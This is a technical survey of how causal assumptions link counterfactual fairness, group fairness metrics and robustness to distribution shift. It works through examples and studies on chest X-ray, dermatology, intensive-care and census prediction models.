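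Developers of text classifiers often test a model by changing something that should not matter. If a restaurant review praises the Mexican food, changing "Mexican" to "Indian" should not change the predicted sentiment. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this test into a definition. Let $X(a)$ be the features that a case would have if a variable $A$ had the value $a$. A predictor $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $A$ if, with probability one,

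$$f(X(a))=f(X(a'))\quad\text{for all }a,a'.$$

If $A$ is a protected attribute, this is counterfactual fairness.

We never observe both $X(a)$ and $X(a')$ for the same case, so we can't check the definition directly, but it has consequences we can check, which depend on the causal graph. Let $C$ be the part of the features that $A$ does not influence. An invariant predictor can use only $C$. Suppose for now that the association between $A$ and the outcome $Y$ is purely spurious, meaning that once we know $A$ and $C$, the remaining features add no information about $Y$.

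In anti-causal prediction, the outcome $Y$ causes $C$, as when pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray. Any path from $C$ to $A$ then starts with $C\leftarrow Y$, and conditioning on $Y$ blocks it. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies $f(X)\perp A\mid Y$, which is equalized odds.

In causal prediction, $C$ influences the outcome $Y$. If a hidden variable $U$ affects both $Y$ and the attribute $A$, the path from $C$ to $A$ is $C\to Y\leftarrow U\to A$. $Y$ is a collider on this path, so the path is blocked unless we condition on $Y$. An invariant predictor therefore satisfies demographic parity, $f(X)\perp A$, and generally violates equalized odds. If $Y$ and $A$ are instead associated because the data set includes or excludes cases depending on both, an invariant predictor again satisfies equalized odds.

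Enforcing the wrong independence can make a model less robust. Veitch and colleagues trained a language model on Amazon reviews with a penalty for violating either demographic parity or equalized odds, then tested it by swapping positive and negative adjectives. One task was to predict whether the product was clothing, which is anti-causal because the product shapes the text. On this task, the parity penalty made the model more sensitive to the swaps, and the equalized odds penalty made it less sensitive. The other task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful, which is causal. Here only the parity penalty reduced the sensitivity. It also helped when the researchers changed the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness, which could push a model trained without a penalty below chance.

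### Equalized odds in anti-causal prediction

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, connect fairness and robustness without asking what it would mean to change a person's sex. They consider environments that differ only in $P(A\mid Y)$, such as the share of women among pneumonia patients and among healthy people. A model's average loss is then a weighted average of its losses in four cells, sick women, sick men, healthy women and healthy men:

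$$R=\sum_y P(y)\sum_a P(a\mid y)\,R_{ay}.$$

Only the weights $P(a\mid y)$ vary between environments. If the model's scores satisfy equalized odds, $R_{ay}$ is the same for both sexes, so changing the weights does not change the average loss in any of these environments. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the best predictor with this stability satisfies equalized odds.

A made-up example shows the constraint's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on 90% of their X-rays and on 10% of other patients' X-rays. The image also reveals the patient's sex. In the training data, 90% of the pneumonia patients are women and 90% of the healthy patients are men. A man with a shadow then has only a 30% chance of pneumonia, so the ordinary model predicts "healthy" for every man and predicts pneumonia only for women with a shadow. The fair model predicts pneumonia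 for every patient with a shadow and "healthy" for everyone else.

| Women among pneumonia patients, and men among healthy ones | Accuracy of the ordinary model | Accuracy of the fair model |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 93.6% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 10% | 66.4% | 90% |

The fair model is more accurate once the share falls below about 79%. In the training data, it flags 74% of the women and 14% of the men, which violates demographic parity. This is unavoidable for a useful predictor with equalized odds when base rates differ. Makar and D'Amour see this as a reason not to enforce parity if accuracy in other environments matters.

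They tested the theory on 21,232 chest X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public data set. They left out many healthy women to produce the same 90% association as in the example, and varied it from 10% to 95% across six test sets. The ordinary network did best on the training mix but got worse quickly as the mix changed. A network with a penalty for violating parity learned the opposite bias, scoring women too low.

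A penalty aimed directly at equalized odds left the predictions somewhat dependent on sex. The network learned from 64 images at a time, and only about two of them showed men with pneumonia, so each estimate of the violation was noisy. A better method first weighted the cases so that sex and pneumonia were unrelated, then penalized any remaining difference between the predictions for men and women. This network was less accurate on the training mix, but it was the most accurate on the mixes that differed most from it and came closest to equalized odds. The researchers had created the association between sex and pneumonia by sampling, so the shifts were exactly the kind the theory covers.

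### Three sources of bias

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) extend the link to three common ways data become biased. They assume that the association is purely spurious and that nothing in the model influences the attribute. Let $Y$ be the recorded outcome, which may be wrong, let $\tilde Y$ be the true outcome, and let $S$ indicate whether a case is in the data set. We see only cases with $S=1$, so we always condition on $S$.

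| Source of bias | Example | Relevant path | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record one group's crimes more often | $C\to\tilde Y\to Y\leftarrow A$ | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Sick people and richer people are likelier to have a laboratory test | $C\to Y\to S\leftarrow A$ | Equalized odds |
| Selection on predictors | People choose a bank depending on their finances and group | $Y\leftarrow C\to S\leftarrow A$ | Calibration by group |

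With measurement error, the recorded outcome is a collider that blocks the path, so $C$ is independent of the group. With selection on the label, conditioning on $S$ opens the path and conditioning on $Y$ blocks it again. With selection on predictors, $C$ differs between the groups in the data, but people with the same $C$ have the same risk regardless of group, so $Y\perp A\mid C$. Anthis and Veitch conclude that in each case a predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies the metric in the last column.

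Wang and Veitch found the same three independences, with the environment replacing the attribute, when the correlation between the outcome and an unknown nuisance such as lighting varies across environments. The counterpart of calibration is $Y\perp E\mid f(X)$, where $E$ is the environment label. In this case, the usable part of the features consists of the outcome's direct causes, and the best invariant predictor is the same in every environment. In the counterpart of equalized odds, the best invariant predictor stays nearly optimal across environments if the outcome's frequency changes little. In the counterpart of demographic parity, invariance guarantees nothing about accuracy in other environments without further assumptions.

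### Accuracy in an unbiased population

The other main theorem of Anthis and Veitch is that the counterfactually fair predictor with the lowest expected loss on the biased training data also has the lowest expected loss of all predictors, fair or not, in a target population without the selection. This holds if the bias came from selection on predictors, or from selection on the label with the same overall frequency of the outcome in both populations.

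The first step of the proof is to show that the best predictor in the target population uses only $C$. The attribute and the outcome are unrelated there, so features that merely reflect the attribute are useless. The second step is to show that $P(Y\mid C)$ is the same in both populations. Selection on predictors leaves it unchanged because selection does not depend on $Y$ given $C$. Selection on the label leaves $P(C\mid Y)$ unchanged, so by Bayes' rule $P(Y\mid C)$ is also unchanged if the outcome is equally frequent in both populations.

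The fairness constraint should make no difference, though, under selection on predictors. $Y\perp A\mid C$ also holds in the training data, so an ordinary model with enough data learns to ignore the attribute without the constraint.

The theorem doesn't cover measurement error, because a model trained on wrong labels learns to predict them. Suppose 40% of each group reoffend, and the police record half of the offences in group 0 and 90% in group 1. The recorded rates are then 20% and 36%. If the groups are equally large and we have no other features, the fair predictor returns 28% for everybody. This has a lower average squared error against the true 40% than predicting 20% and 36%, but it is still far too low.

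Anthis and Veitch checked these results on Adult, a standard collection of US census records for predicting income. They assigned people at random to two groups and, for most of group 1, changed the recorded race to "Other", so that the group influenced a feature but not income. Then they introduced each kind of bias into the training data. The table gives accuracy in the original, unbiased population:

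| Bias in the training data | Ordinary model | Model without the attribute | Fair model | Model trained on unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 80.3% | 81.1% | 82.0% | 86.7% |
| Selection on the label | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Selection on predictors | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.8% |

With selection on the label, the fair model did as well as the one trained on unbiased data, although leaving out the protected attribute worked almost as well. With measurement error, the fair model recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy. In each case, its gap was at most 0.004 on the fairness metric that the theory predicts it should satisfy, and between 0.08 and 0.82 on the other two. Because the protected attribute was synthetic, the experiment confirms the mathematics but can't show how often real attributes meet its assumptions.

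The fair model itself depends on those assumptions. It averages the ordinary model's predictions for $A=0$ and $A=1$, weighted by group size, and leaves the person's other features unchanged. In the earlier example of a test that lowers everyone's score in group 1 by ten points, suppose the outcome is preparation. The ordinary model predicts $X$ in group 0 and $X+10$ in group 1, so the average is $X+5$ if the groups are the same size. Someone who scored 60 in group 1 gets a prediction of 65, but in group 0 the same person would have scored 70 and gotten a prediction of 75. The method fails because the score reflects both the group and the person's preparation.

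### Testing counterfactual fairness with group metrics

If a predictor violates the metric that matches the causal graph, it can't be counterfactually fair, apart from an exception for calibration described below. Satisfying the metric is much weaker evidence that a predictor is counterfactually fair, because the "if and only if" results of Anthis and Veitch assume faithfulness, which means that no two effects cancel exactly. That assumption excludes cases like the predictor that satisfied demographic parity while ranking group 1 backwards.

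*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that, without this assumption, no set of independences limits how often a yes-or-no prediction would change if people's group changed. For example, suppose a model gives a positive prediction to half of each group. Parity then holds exactly, but the data are consistent both with a world where changing people's group would change nobody's prediction and with one where it would change everybody's.

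They also prove that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a counterfactually fair predictor can use only variables that the attribute does not influence. If the attribute influences every variable, only constant predictions are fair. The ten-point test is an exception because the group shifts every score by exactly the same amount.

The proof for calibration has a different gap, because it treats the prediction as if it carried all the information in $C$. Suppose some borrowers have a 60% chance of repaying and others a 90% chance, and a bank predicts "will repay" for both. Changing a borrower's group doesn't change the prediction, so the prediction is counterfactually fair. But if 80% of group 0's borrowers have the 60% chance and 80% of group 1's have the 90% chance, the prediction is right for 66% of group 0 and 84% of group 1, so calibration fails. Calibration holds if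 the bank instead reports each borrower's probability of repaying.

Selection also makes a fair predictor harder to build. It can make the attribute and the background variables dependent, as in the law school survey, but most methods fit a model that assumes they are independent, as Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) point out in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. They imagine a law school applicant with a disability that halves the time available for study. Someone who got that far would probably have been an exceptional applicant without the disability, but the usual model assumes they would have been an average one. The theorems about selection correctly describe the best fair predictor, but fitting a standard causal model to the selected data may not produce it.

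### Features that reflect both the attribute and the outcome

All the guarantees of best accuracy so far require the association to be purely spurious. Veitch and colleagues give a simple counterexample for when it is not, in which the only feature is $X=\mathrm{AND}(Y,A)$. Suppose a disease ($Y$) causes a rash ($X$) that is visible only on light skin ($A$). A sick person's rash would appear or disappear if their skin colour changed, so an invariant predictor must give the same answer with and without it. Since the rash is the only feature, the predictor is a constant, the disease's overall frequency.

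Suppose 20% of people have the disease, whatever their skin colour, and half of the population has light skin. Predicting 20% for everybody has a mean squared error of 0.16. Predicting 100% for people with the rash and 20% for the rest has an error of 0.096. If the mix of skin colours among the sick changes, the second rule is never worse than the constant, because a visible rash always means disease. So the invariant predictor, which is the constant, is neither the most accurate nor the safest choice. It treats the two groups equally by ignoring a sure sign of disease in light-skinned patients. This doesn't help dark-skinned patients, who need a test that works on dark skin.

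Less extreme versions are common. Makar and D'Amour mention electrocardiograms, where the same heart condition looks very different in a child and an adult. A model needs the patient's age to interpret the recording properly, so their description of the best stable predictor no longer applies.

Mixed features also undermine the popular remedy of balancing the training data so that the attribute and the outcome are unrelated. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues tested this remedy in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024), using images of handwritten digits with a strip of coloured noise at the top. When the colour depended only on the attribute, balancing raised accuracy in the worst-off group from 38% to 84%, measured on data where attribute and digit were unrelated. When the colour depended on both the attribute and the digit, accuracy in the worst-off group was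 zero even after balancing. Adding a penalty for violating equalized odds then helped a good deal.

Balancing can also discard information in causal prediction with a hidden confounder, even when the association is purely spurious. In this setting, $C$ is independent of the attribute in the original data. Balancing changes how common each combination of attribute and outcome is, and since $C$ affects the outcome, this makes $C$ correlated with the attribute. A parity penalty that would have been harmless on the original data now removes useful information from $C$. In an experiment on the helpfulness of reviews, models trained with the penalty were more accurate when trained on the original data than on balanced data.

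### When the attribute affects a cause of the outcome

In causal prediction, a mixed feature is a mediator between the attribute and the outcome. Typically, this is a feature like poverty. If discrimination makes one group poorer and poverty makes people ill, the groups really differ in health. Poverty is then a direct cause of illness and a good feature for robust prediction, but it also carries the disparity into the predictions.

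A small model shows the conflict. Let two equally large groups have $A=0$ and $A=1$, let $W$ measure poverty and $Y$ illness, and let the noise terms be independent with mean zero and variance one:

$$W=\beta A+U_W,\qquad Y=W+U_Y.$$

In the training data $\beta=2$, so group 1 is poorer and sicker. The best counterfactually fair predictor subtracts the group's effect on poverty and adds the population average, which gives $W-2A+1$. In the table, the gap is the average prediction for group 1 minus that for group 0. The last two columns describe a later period, after reforms removed the group's effect on poverty.

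| Predictor | Error, $\beta=2$ | Gap, $\beta=2$ | Error, $\beta=0$ | Gap, $\beta=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty, $W$ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactually fair, $W-2A+1$ | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| No features, constant 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The causal predictor has the lowest error in both periods, and its gap shrinks only when the real gap does. The fair predictor's error is also stable, but its fairness is not, because it keeps correcting for a disadvantage that no longer exists. Dropping poverty keeps the gap at zero but discards the information poverty provides about differences within each group.

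Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, analyze a similar linear model and calculate how much accuracy a predictor loses for each causal path it has to ignore. They conclude that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension. Their criterion limits the direct and indirect effects separately, so it excludes $W-2A+1$, whose direct effect of −2 cancels its indirect effect of 2, and allows only the constant predictor. They also measure accuracy in the population that supplied the training data, whereas Anthis and Veitch measure it in a population where group and outcome are unrelated.

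*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) goes further and measures accuracy in an imagined "fair" world, where protected attributes have no causal effect on the outcome. It shows that in this world the group metrics no longer conflict and fairness goes together with accuracy. In the poverty example, suppose that everyone in the fair world is only as poor as they would be in group 0. The best predictor there is $W-2A$, with an error of 1. Its error for the actual patients is 3, because it underestimates illness in group 1 by two points.

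The relevant population depends partly on whether the disparity is real, which the training data may not show. If one group has more recorded offences than another among people with the same features, the police may be recording more of that group's crimes, or an unmeasured disadvantage may be leading to more crime. In a causal graph, both explanations give an arrow from the attribute to the recorded outcome, and both can fit the same data. The gap is an error to remove if it comes from police recording, but part of what the model is supposed to predict if it comes from disadvantage.

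Which predictor is better also depends on what the prediction is for. A clinic that uses the poverty model to decide who gets a home nurse should prefer the causal predictor, because the fair one would underestimate the needs of the poorer group by one point on average. An insurer that used the causal predictor to set premiums would charge that group more because of the effects of discrimination, so the fair predictor may be the better choice in that case despite its larger error.

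## Why fairness at one site fails at another

In the poverty model, the causal predictor kept its accuracy after the reforms, but the gap between its average predictions for the two groups changed. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar example to prove that data from one site can be enough to guarantee accuracy, but not fairness, at another.

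### When accuracy and fairness carry over

Let $V$ be the features a model $f$ uses, which may include the protected attribute $A$. Add the environment node $E$ to the causal graph, with $E=0$ at the old site and $E=1$ at the new one. Each property of the model then carries over under its own condition:

| What stays the same | Sufficient condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate among people with the same features | $Y\perp E\mid V$ | The same features imply the same risk at both sites |
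| Demographic parity gap | $V\perp E\mid A$ | Each group has the same mix of features at both sites |
| Equalized odds gap | $V\perp E\mid A,Y$ | So do the sick members of each group, and the healthy ones |

The proof for equalized odds takes one line. The prediction depends only on $V$, so

$$P(f(V)=1\mid y,a,E=1)=\sum_{v:\,f(v)=1}P(v\mid y,a,E=1)=\sum_{v:\,f(v)=1}P(v\mid y,a,E=0).$$

The right side is the rate at the old site, so each group's error rates and the gap between groups stay the same. The same argument without $y$ proves the result for demographic parity. Under the first condition, average accuracy can still change if the new site has more patients whose outcomes are hard to predict.

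Suppose a model flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in both groups, and 30% of each group is sick. It flags 38% of each group, so it satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. At a new site, 60% of group 1 is sick, while group 0 stays at 30%. If the disease looks the same there, the model still satisfies equalized odds, but it violates demographic parity because it now flags 56% of group 1 and 38% of group 0. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, prove a general version of this result for the internal representation a network computes from its input. If only the groups' disease rates change, a representation that is independent of group among people with the same outcome stays so, but one that is independent of group overall generally does not.

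Keeping both accuracy and fairness across sites is much harder than keeping either alone. Suppose the protected attribute is among the features and no combination of features rules out either outcome. If the equalized odds condition holds and a group's disease rate rises, Bayes' rule implies that the risk for patients with the same features rises too, which violates the accuracy condition. The two conditions together therefore require each group to have the same disease rate and the same mix of features at both sites. The sites may differ only in the sizes of the groups and in variables that the model leaves out. The same limits apply when the accuracy condition is combined with the one for demographic parity.

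### Selecting features for both

Singh and colleagues turn these conditions into a procedure for choosing features. The modeller draws a causal graph with arrows from $E$ to every mechanism that might change. The procedure needs outcome data from only one site.

1. Train a model on every subset of the features and rank the subsets by error.
2. Go down the ranking to the first subset that satisfies both the accuracy condition and the chosen fairness condition in the graph.
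3. Train the final model on that subset with an ordinary fairness constraint.

If no subset qualifies, the procedure returns no model. If a subset does qualify, the final model has the smallest worst-case error of all fair predictors across the sites that meet the conditions. The proof covers demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal true negative rates, but not equalized odds, which requires both rates to be equal. For counterfactual fairness, the subset must satisfy the accuracy condition and contain no descendants of the protected attribute.

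Their main illustration is a simulated flu diagnosis. Age group and exposure to the virus influence flu, and flu raises body temperature. Clinics differ in the ages of their patients and in how well they measure temperature. Temperature is therefore a collider between flu and the clinic, so the procedure drops it. Under a large shift, dropping temperature kept accuracy high but violated equalized odds more than using all the features did, probably because the model then relied more on age. Choosing features for robustness alone can therefore make a model less fair. Adding the fairness constraint removed most of the violation with little loss of accuracy. Under a small shift, dropping temperature reduced accuracy, as in the earlier comparisons of causal and ordinary predictors.

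Singh and colleagues also predicted acute kidney injury in 24,852 hospital admissions. To imitate a new site, they removed half of the women from the training data and deleted the blood urea nitrogen result for half of the test patients. Their graph implied that the model should not use that result.

| Model | Largest violation of equalized odds | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.040 | 0.626 |
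| Without blood urea nitrogen | 0.037 | 0.651 |
| All features, with fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.620 |
| Without blood urea nitrogen, with fairness constraint | 0.019 | 0.645 |

The constraint roughly halved the violation with either set of features, so selecting features contributed almost nothing to fairness here, though it did improve accuracy. All the patients came from one hospital. The researchers also replaced the deleted results with the average, and they acknowledge that the experiment partly measures how well the models perform with those replacements.

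### Testing which mechanisms changed

A hospital needs outcome data from the new site to check the conditions for any fairness criterion except demographic parity. With that data, it can test which arrows leave the environment node. Schrouff and colleagues test whether each variable's distribution given its causal parents differs between the sites. Comparing only the variable's overall distribution can mislead because the parents' distributions may differ too. Suppose 2% of young patients and 10% of old patients have skin cancer at both sites, but 80% of patients are young at one site and 50% at the other. The overall rates are then 3.6% and 6%, although the risk at each age is the same.

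Their test removes such indirect differences by weighting:

1. Train a classifier to predict a patient's site from the variable's parents, and use it to estimate how common each combination of parent values is at each site.
2. Weight each patient by $1/P(\mathrm{pa}\mid E=e)$, so that every combination counts equally at both sites.
3. Compare the weighted averages of the variable, and repeat this on resampled data. A significant difference indicates an arrow from $E$.

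In the example, young and old patients now count equally, and the cancer rate is 6% at both sites. Images have too many dimensions to compare directly, so the researchers compare the outputs of a network trained to predict the diagnosis from the image. When they compared a data set with itself, the test gave a false alarm about 5% of the time, as expected. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one because the test needs large samples and compares only averages.

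They applied the test to a network that diagnoses skin conditions from photographs, age and sex. It had learned from 12,024 cases handled by an American teledermatology service. The table shows how often the correct diagnosis was among the network's top three:

| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
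| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |
| Largest gap | 1.05 points | 12.86 points | 21.3 points |

Testing only on American patients would have suggested that the network was fair across age groups. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the American patients. Among patients of the same age and sex, three conditions differed in frequency between the two countries. The images also differed between countries among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, older women with one kind of benign growth had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. Demographics, labels and images had all shifted, so none of the three transfer conditions held.

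A different mix of diseases doesn't fully explain the Colombian gap, because the relation between age and accuracy also changed within single conditions. For the benign growth, accuracy rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States, although there were few patients.

The second application used data from one Boston hospital. The researchers trained a network on 80% of 17,641 patients in general intensive care units to predict whether a patient would stay longer than three days, and also tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the cardiac units, but the gap between the sexes grew from about 1% to 2.7%. The gap between age groups remained about 7%, but the pattern across the groups was different. Accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 rose from 78.8% to 83.2%, while accuracy for older patients barely changed.

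The test found shifts in age, sex, five previous illnesses and treatments, but none in laboratory results, vital signs or length of stay. The reason for admission probably influences all of these variables, but the network did not include it.

### Remedies for a compound shift

Correcting a model for fairness at the old site can make it less fair at the new one. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted the intensive-care predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. In the general units, the accuracy gap fell from 7% to 0.8%. In the cardiac units, it rose to 11.4%, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16.

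Feature selection also did not help, because no set of observed variables satisfied the conditions in the intensive-care graph. In the simplified graphs the researchers analyzed, Singh and colleagues' procedure keeps informative features besides demographics only when the demographic mix alone shifts. This agrees with the argument above that the conditions jointly allow little else to change within a group. Feature selection would also make little sense for photographs, because it would mean selecting individual pixels.

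More varied training data did not solve the problem. When the researchers trained a network on the American and Australian images together, the largest gap between age groups was 4.33% on similar patients but 11.4% in Colombia. The combined data differed from the Colombian data in new ways, including the frequency of cancers.

Schrouff and colleagues therefore propose remedies beyond changing the algorithm. Developers could choose tasks where errors do less harm or where clinical safeguards exist, and could predict intermediate results, such as the outline of a lesion, instead of a diagnosis. They could also collect data early from the places where they expect to use the model, and use medical knowledge to construct features that keep their meaning across sites. A hospital could first run the model alongside normal practice without letting it influence care, retrain it on local patients if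 necessary, and then keep monitoring it. The study did not test these proposals, but most don't depend on the correct causal graph.

### Thousands of chest X-ray models

Two failures can't show how often fairness fails to transfer. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. The networks covered four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, or sex and race together) and six training methods, each with 12 settings and three random starts. The researchers measured fairness by the gap between groups in the rate of errors that leave illness undetected. This is the false positive rate for a network that labels X-rays as normal and the false negative rate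 for one that detects a disease.

Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, for every task and grouping. Fairness was much less consistent. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with groups defined by age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For detecting collapsed lungs, with groups defined by sex and race, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, positive but below 0.5 in three, and at least 0.5 in the other eight.

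To see where a new gap comes from, Yang and colleagues divide it up:

$$\text{new gap}=\text{old gap}+(\text{change for one group}-\text{change for the other}).$$

At Stanford, a network trained on the hospital's own X-rays wrongly called patients healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. A small gap at one site can therefore grow at another if the shift between sites affects one group more than the other.

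Yang and colleagues then asked how a developer with data from only one site should choose a network. They considered only networks with nearly the best accuracy and compared eight rules for choosing among them, across 42 combinations of data set, task and grouping. Choosing the network whose internal representation revealed least about the patient's group gave smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. They measured how much a representation revealed by freezing the network and training a simple classifier to predict the group from the representation.

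DANN, which penalizes a network if a second network can predict the group from its representation, was the best training method on average. The p-values for these comparisons, as small as $10^{-117}$, greatly overstate the evidence. They appear to come from 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, and more resamples would make them even smaller.

### What less demographic information implies about causal features

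The X-ray results fit a causal explanation. If a network uses signs of age as a shortcut for disease, its errors depend on how age and disease are related at the training site, and that relation can differ at another site. A network with less information about age has less opportunity to use that shortcut.

But the study did not compare causal with non-causal features, because nobody knows which parts of the networks' representations are causes, effects or neither. Diagnosis from X-rays is also largely anti-causal, so the argument for using only the outcome's causes doesn't apply. A representation may reveal a patient's group without the network using it as a shortcut. For example, if a disease is more common in old people, even a perfect set of disease signs reveals something about age. Yang and colleagues add that demographic variables can influence a disease, as sex does for breast cancer,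 and removing all dependence on such a variable would be a mistake.

DANN's success is also hard to reconcile with the theory of counterfactual invariance. Under that theory, in an anti-causal problem with a purely spurious association, a representation should be independent of group among patients with the same diagnosis. DANN aims for independence among all patients, which leads to demographic parity. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that aims for independence within each diagnosis, and it did not do best.

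Parikh and colleagues suggest that such methods help because they fail at their stated aim. In their experiments, most common methods left much of the demographic information in place, so the earlier gains may come from a general restraint on the network during training. They then used a method that removes the information more successfully. The table shows the resulting equalized odds gap on three sets of tabular data:

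| Data | Ordinary training | Independent of group | Independent of group given the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US income) | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Removing the information from the whole population widened this gap in all three cases. It also lowered the AUROC on Adult from 0.89 to 0.79, while conditional removal lowered it only to 0.86. These experiments did not involve new sites, so they don't refute Yang and colleagues' finding that networks with less demographic information were often fairer at other sites. But they make it risky to conclude that removing all of that information would be better still.

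*CIPHER* (2026) uses causal assumptions about images more directly, by generating synthetic training images along different causal pathways in a model of how medical images are formed. Combining complementary pathways raised the average AUROC and narrowed the gaps between groups under distribution shift.

### Why the best predictor can have unequal errors

All of these studies treat a larger gap as a failure of the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor usually performs unequally when groups differ in health. Suppose patients have either a 5% or a 60% risk, which the features reveal completely, and the two groups differ only in how many patients have each risk. The most accurate yes-or-no predictor flags everyone at 60%:

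| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 60% risk | 20% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 9.5% | 63% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 2% |

No model using these features could be more accurate for either group. Group 1 has more patients whose outcomes are uncertain. To check this explanation, Pfohl and colleagues compare the model's accuracy in each group with its accuracy in the whole population, weighted to have that group's mix of features. Here, when the population is weighted to match group 1, the model's accuracy is 67%, the same as in group 1 itself, so the mix of features accounts for the gap.

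Which variable to match depends on how the groups differ. The last column applies to a model that doesn't have the group as an input:

| Difference between the groups | Example | Matching that removes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Features differ, but the same features imply the same risk | One group is older | Features |
| The disease rate differs, but the disease looks the same | The disease is more common in one group | Outcome |
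| The same features imply different risks | One group has an unrecorded exposure | Neither |
| The disease looks different | A rash is harder to see on dark skin | Neither |

In the last three cases, the model would generally predict better with the group as an input. If it is then the best possible predictor for each group, matching on predicted risk removes the gap in all four cases.

The causal assumption therefore affects how to interpret a gap between groups and what to do about it. If older patients have more conditions that are hard to tell apart, doctors need a better test or more information, and retraining on the same features won't help much. If a disease looks different in one group, the model may need the group as an input or more examples from it. Researchers would have to repeat the analysis at a new site, because the gap can grow when the groups' health diverges, even if the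 model predicts as well as any model could.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Matching on features accounted for more of the gaps in predicting income than in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group.

Matching can fail to expose a bad model. If the same features imply the same risk in every group, even a model that predicts at random will have equal error rates across groups after matching on features, provided that it does not use the group as an input. Matching is also uninformative when the features reveal the group almost perfectly, as medical images sometimes do. Each kind of image then occurs in only one group, so matching appears to explain any gap, whatever caused it. The approach also assumes that the data represent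 the intended patients, that the recorded outcomes are unbiased and that accurate prediction serves everyone's interests.

### Ranking errors and threshold errors

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of unequal errors. A model may be worse at ranking sick patients above healthy ones in one group, which lowers that group's AUROC. Or it may rank patients equally well in both groups but give one group higher scores, so a shared threshold produces more false alarms in that group.

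The researchers tested 117 chest X-ray models at each of the two hospitals that recorded race. None of the models had a significant difference in AUROC between racial groups at either hospital. But false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median difference of 6. The same pattern appeared in another 299 models, including some trained on racially balanced data.

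A difference in how common the findings are cannot explain this on its own. If that were the only difference between groups, a model without race as an input would have the same false positive rate in every group, according to Pfohl and colleagues' analysis. The X-rays without the finding must also differ between groups, perhaps because of other illnesses, the way staff took the images, or different errors in the labels.

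Lotfinia and colleagues tested each hospital separately because pooling their data can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. All 552 Hispanic patients in their test data came from Boston, while 1,082 of the 1,407 Asian patients came from Stanford. Comparing these two groups in the pooled data therefore largely means comparing the two hospitals.

They recommend that hospitals examine the threshold for each group before retraining a model. This takes less work than retraining, but they did not test whether adjusting thresholds removes the gaps. Since the size of the gap differed between the two hospitals, thresholds that equalize false alarms at one may not equalize them at the other.

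## Why causal features are hard to define in images and text

In a table, a modeller can ask whether each column influences the outcome. A chest X-ray at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for neural networks, instead consists of 50,176 brightness values, and it makes no sense to ask which of them cause pneumonia.

A pixel has no fixed meaning. In chest X-rays, the same pixel may show a rib in one patient and lung in the next, and if a patient stands a centimetre further left, nearly all the pixel values change even though the patient's condition is the same. Words keep more of their meaning, but their role depends on the rest of the text. For example, "Ana never plays the piano" contradicts "Ana plays the piano every day", but "Ana never skips the piano" does not, although both contain "never".

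Diagnosis from images is also mostly anti-causal, so a method that kept only the direct causes of pneumonia would discard the whole X-ray. However, *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) points out that the image influences the label when an expert outlines a tumour on a scan. But for diagnosis, the realistic aim is to find features that the disease produces in the same way everywhere.

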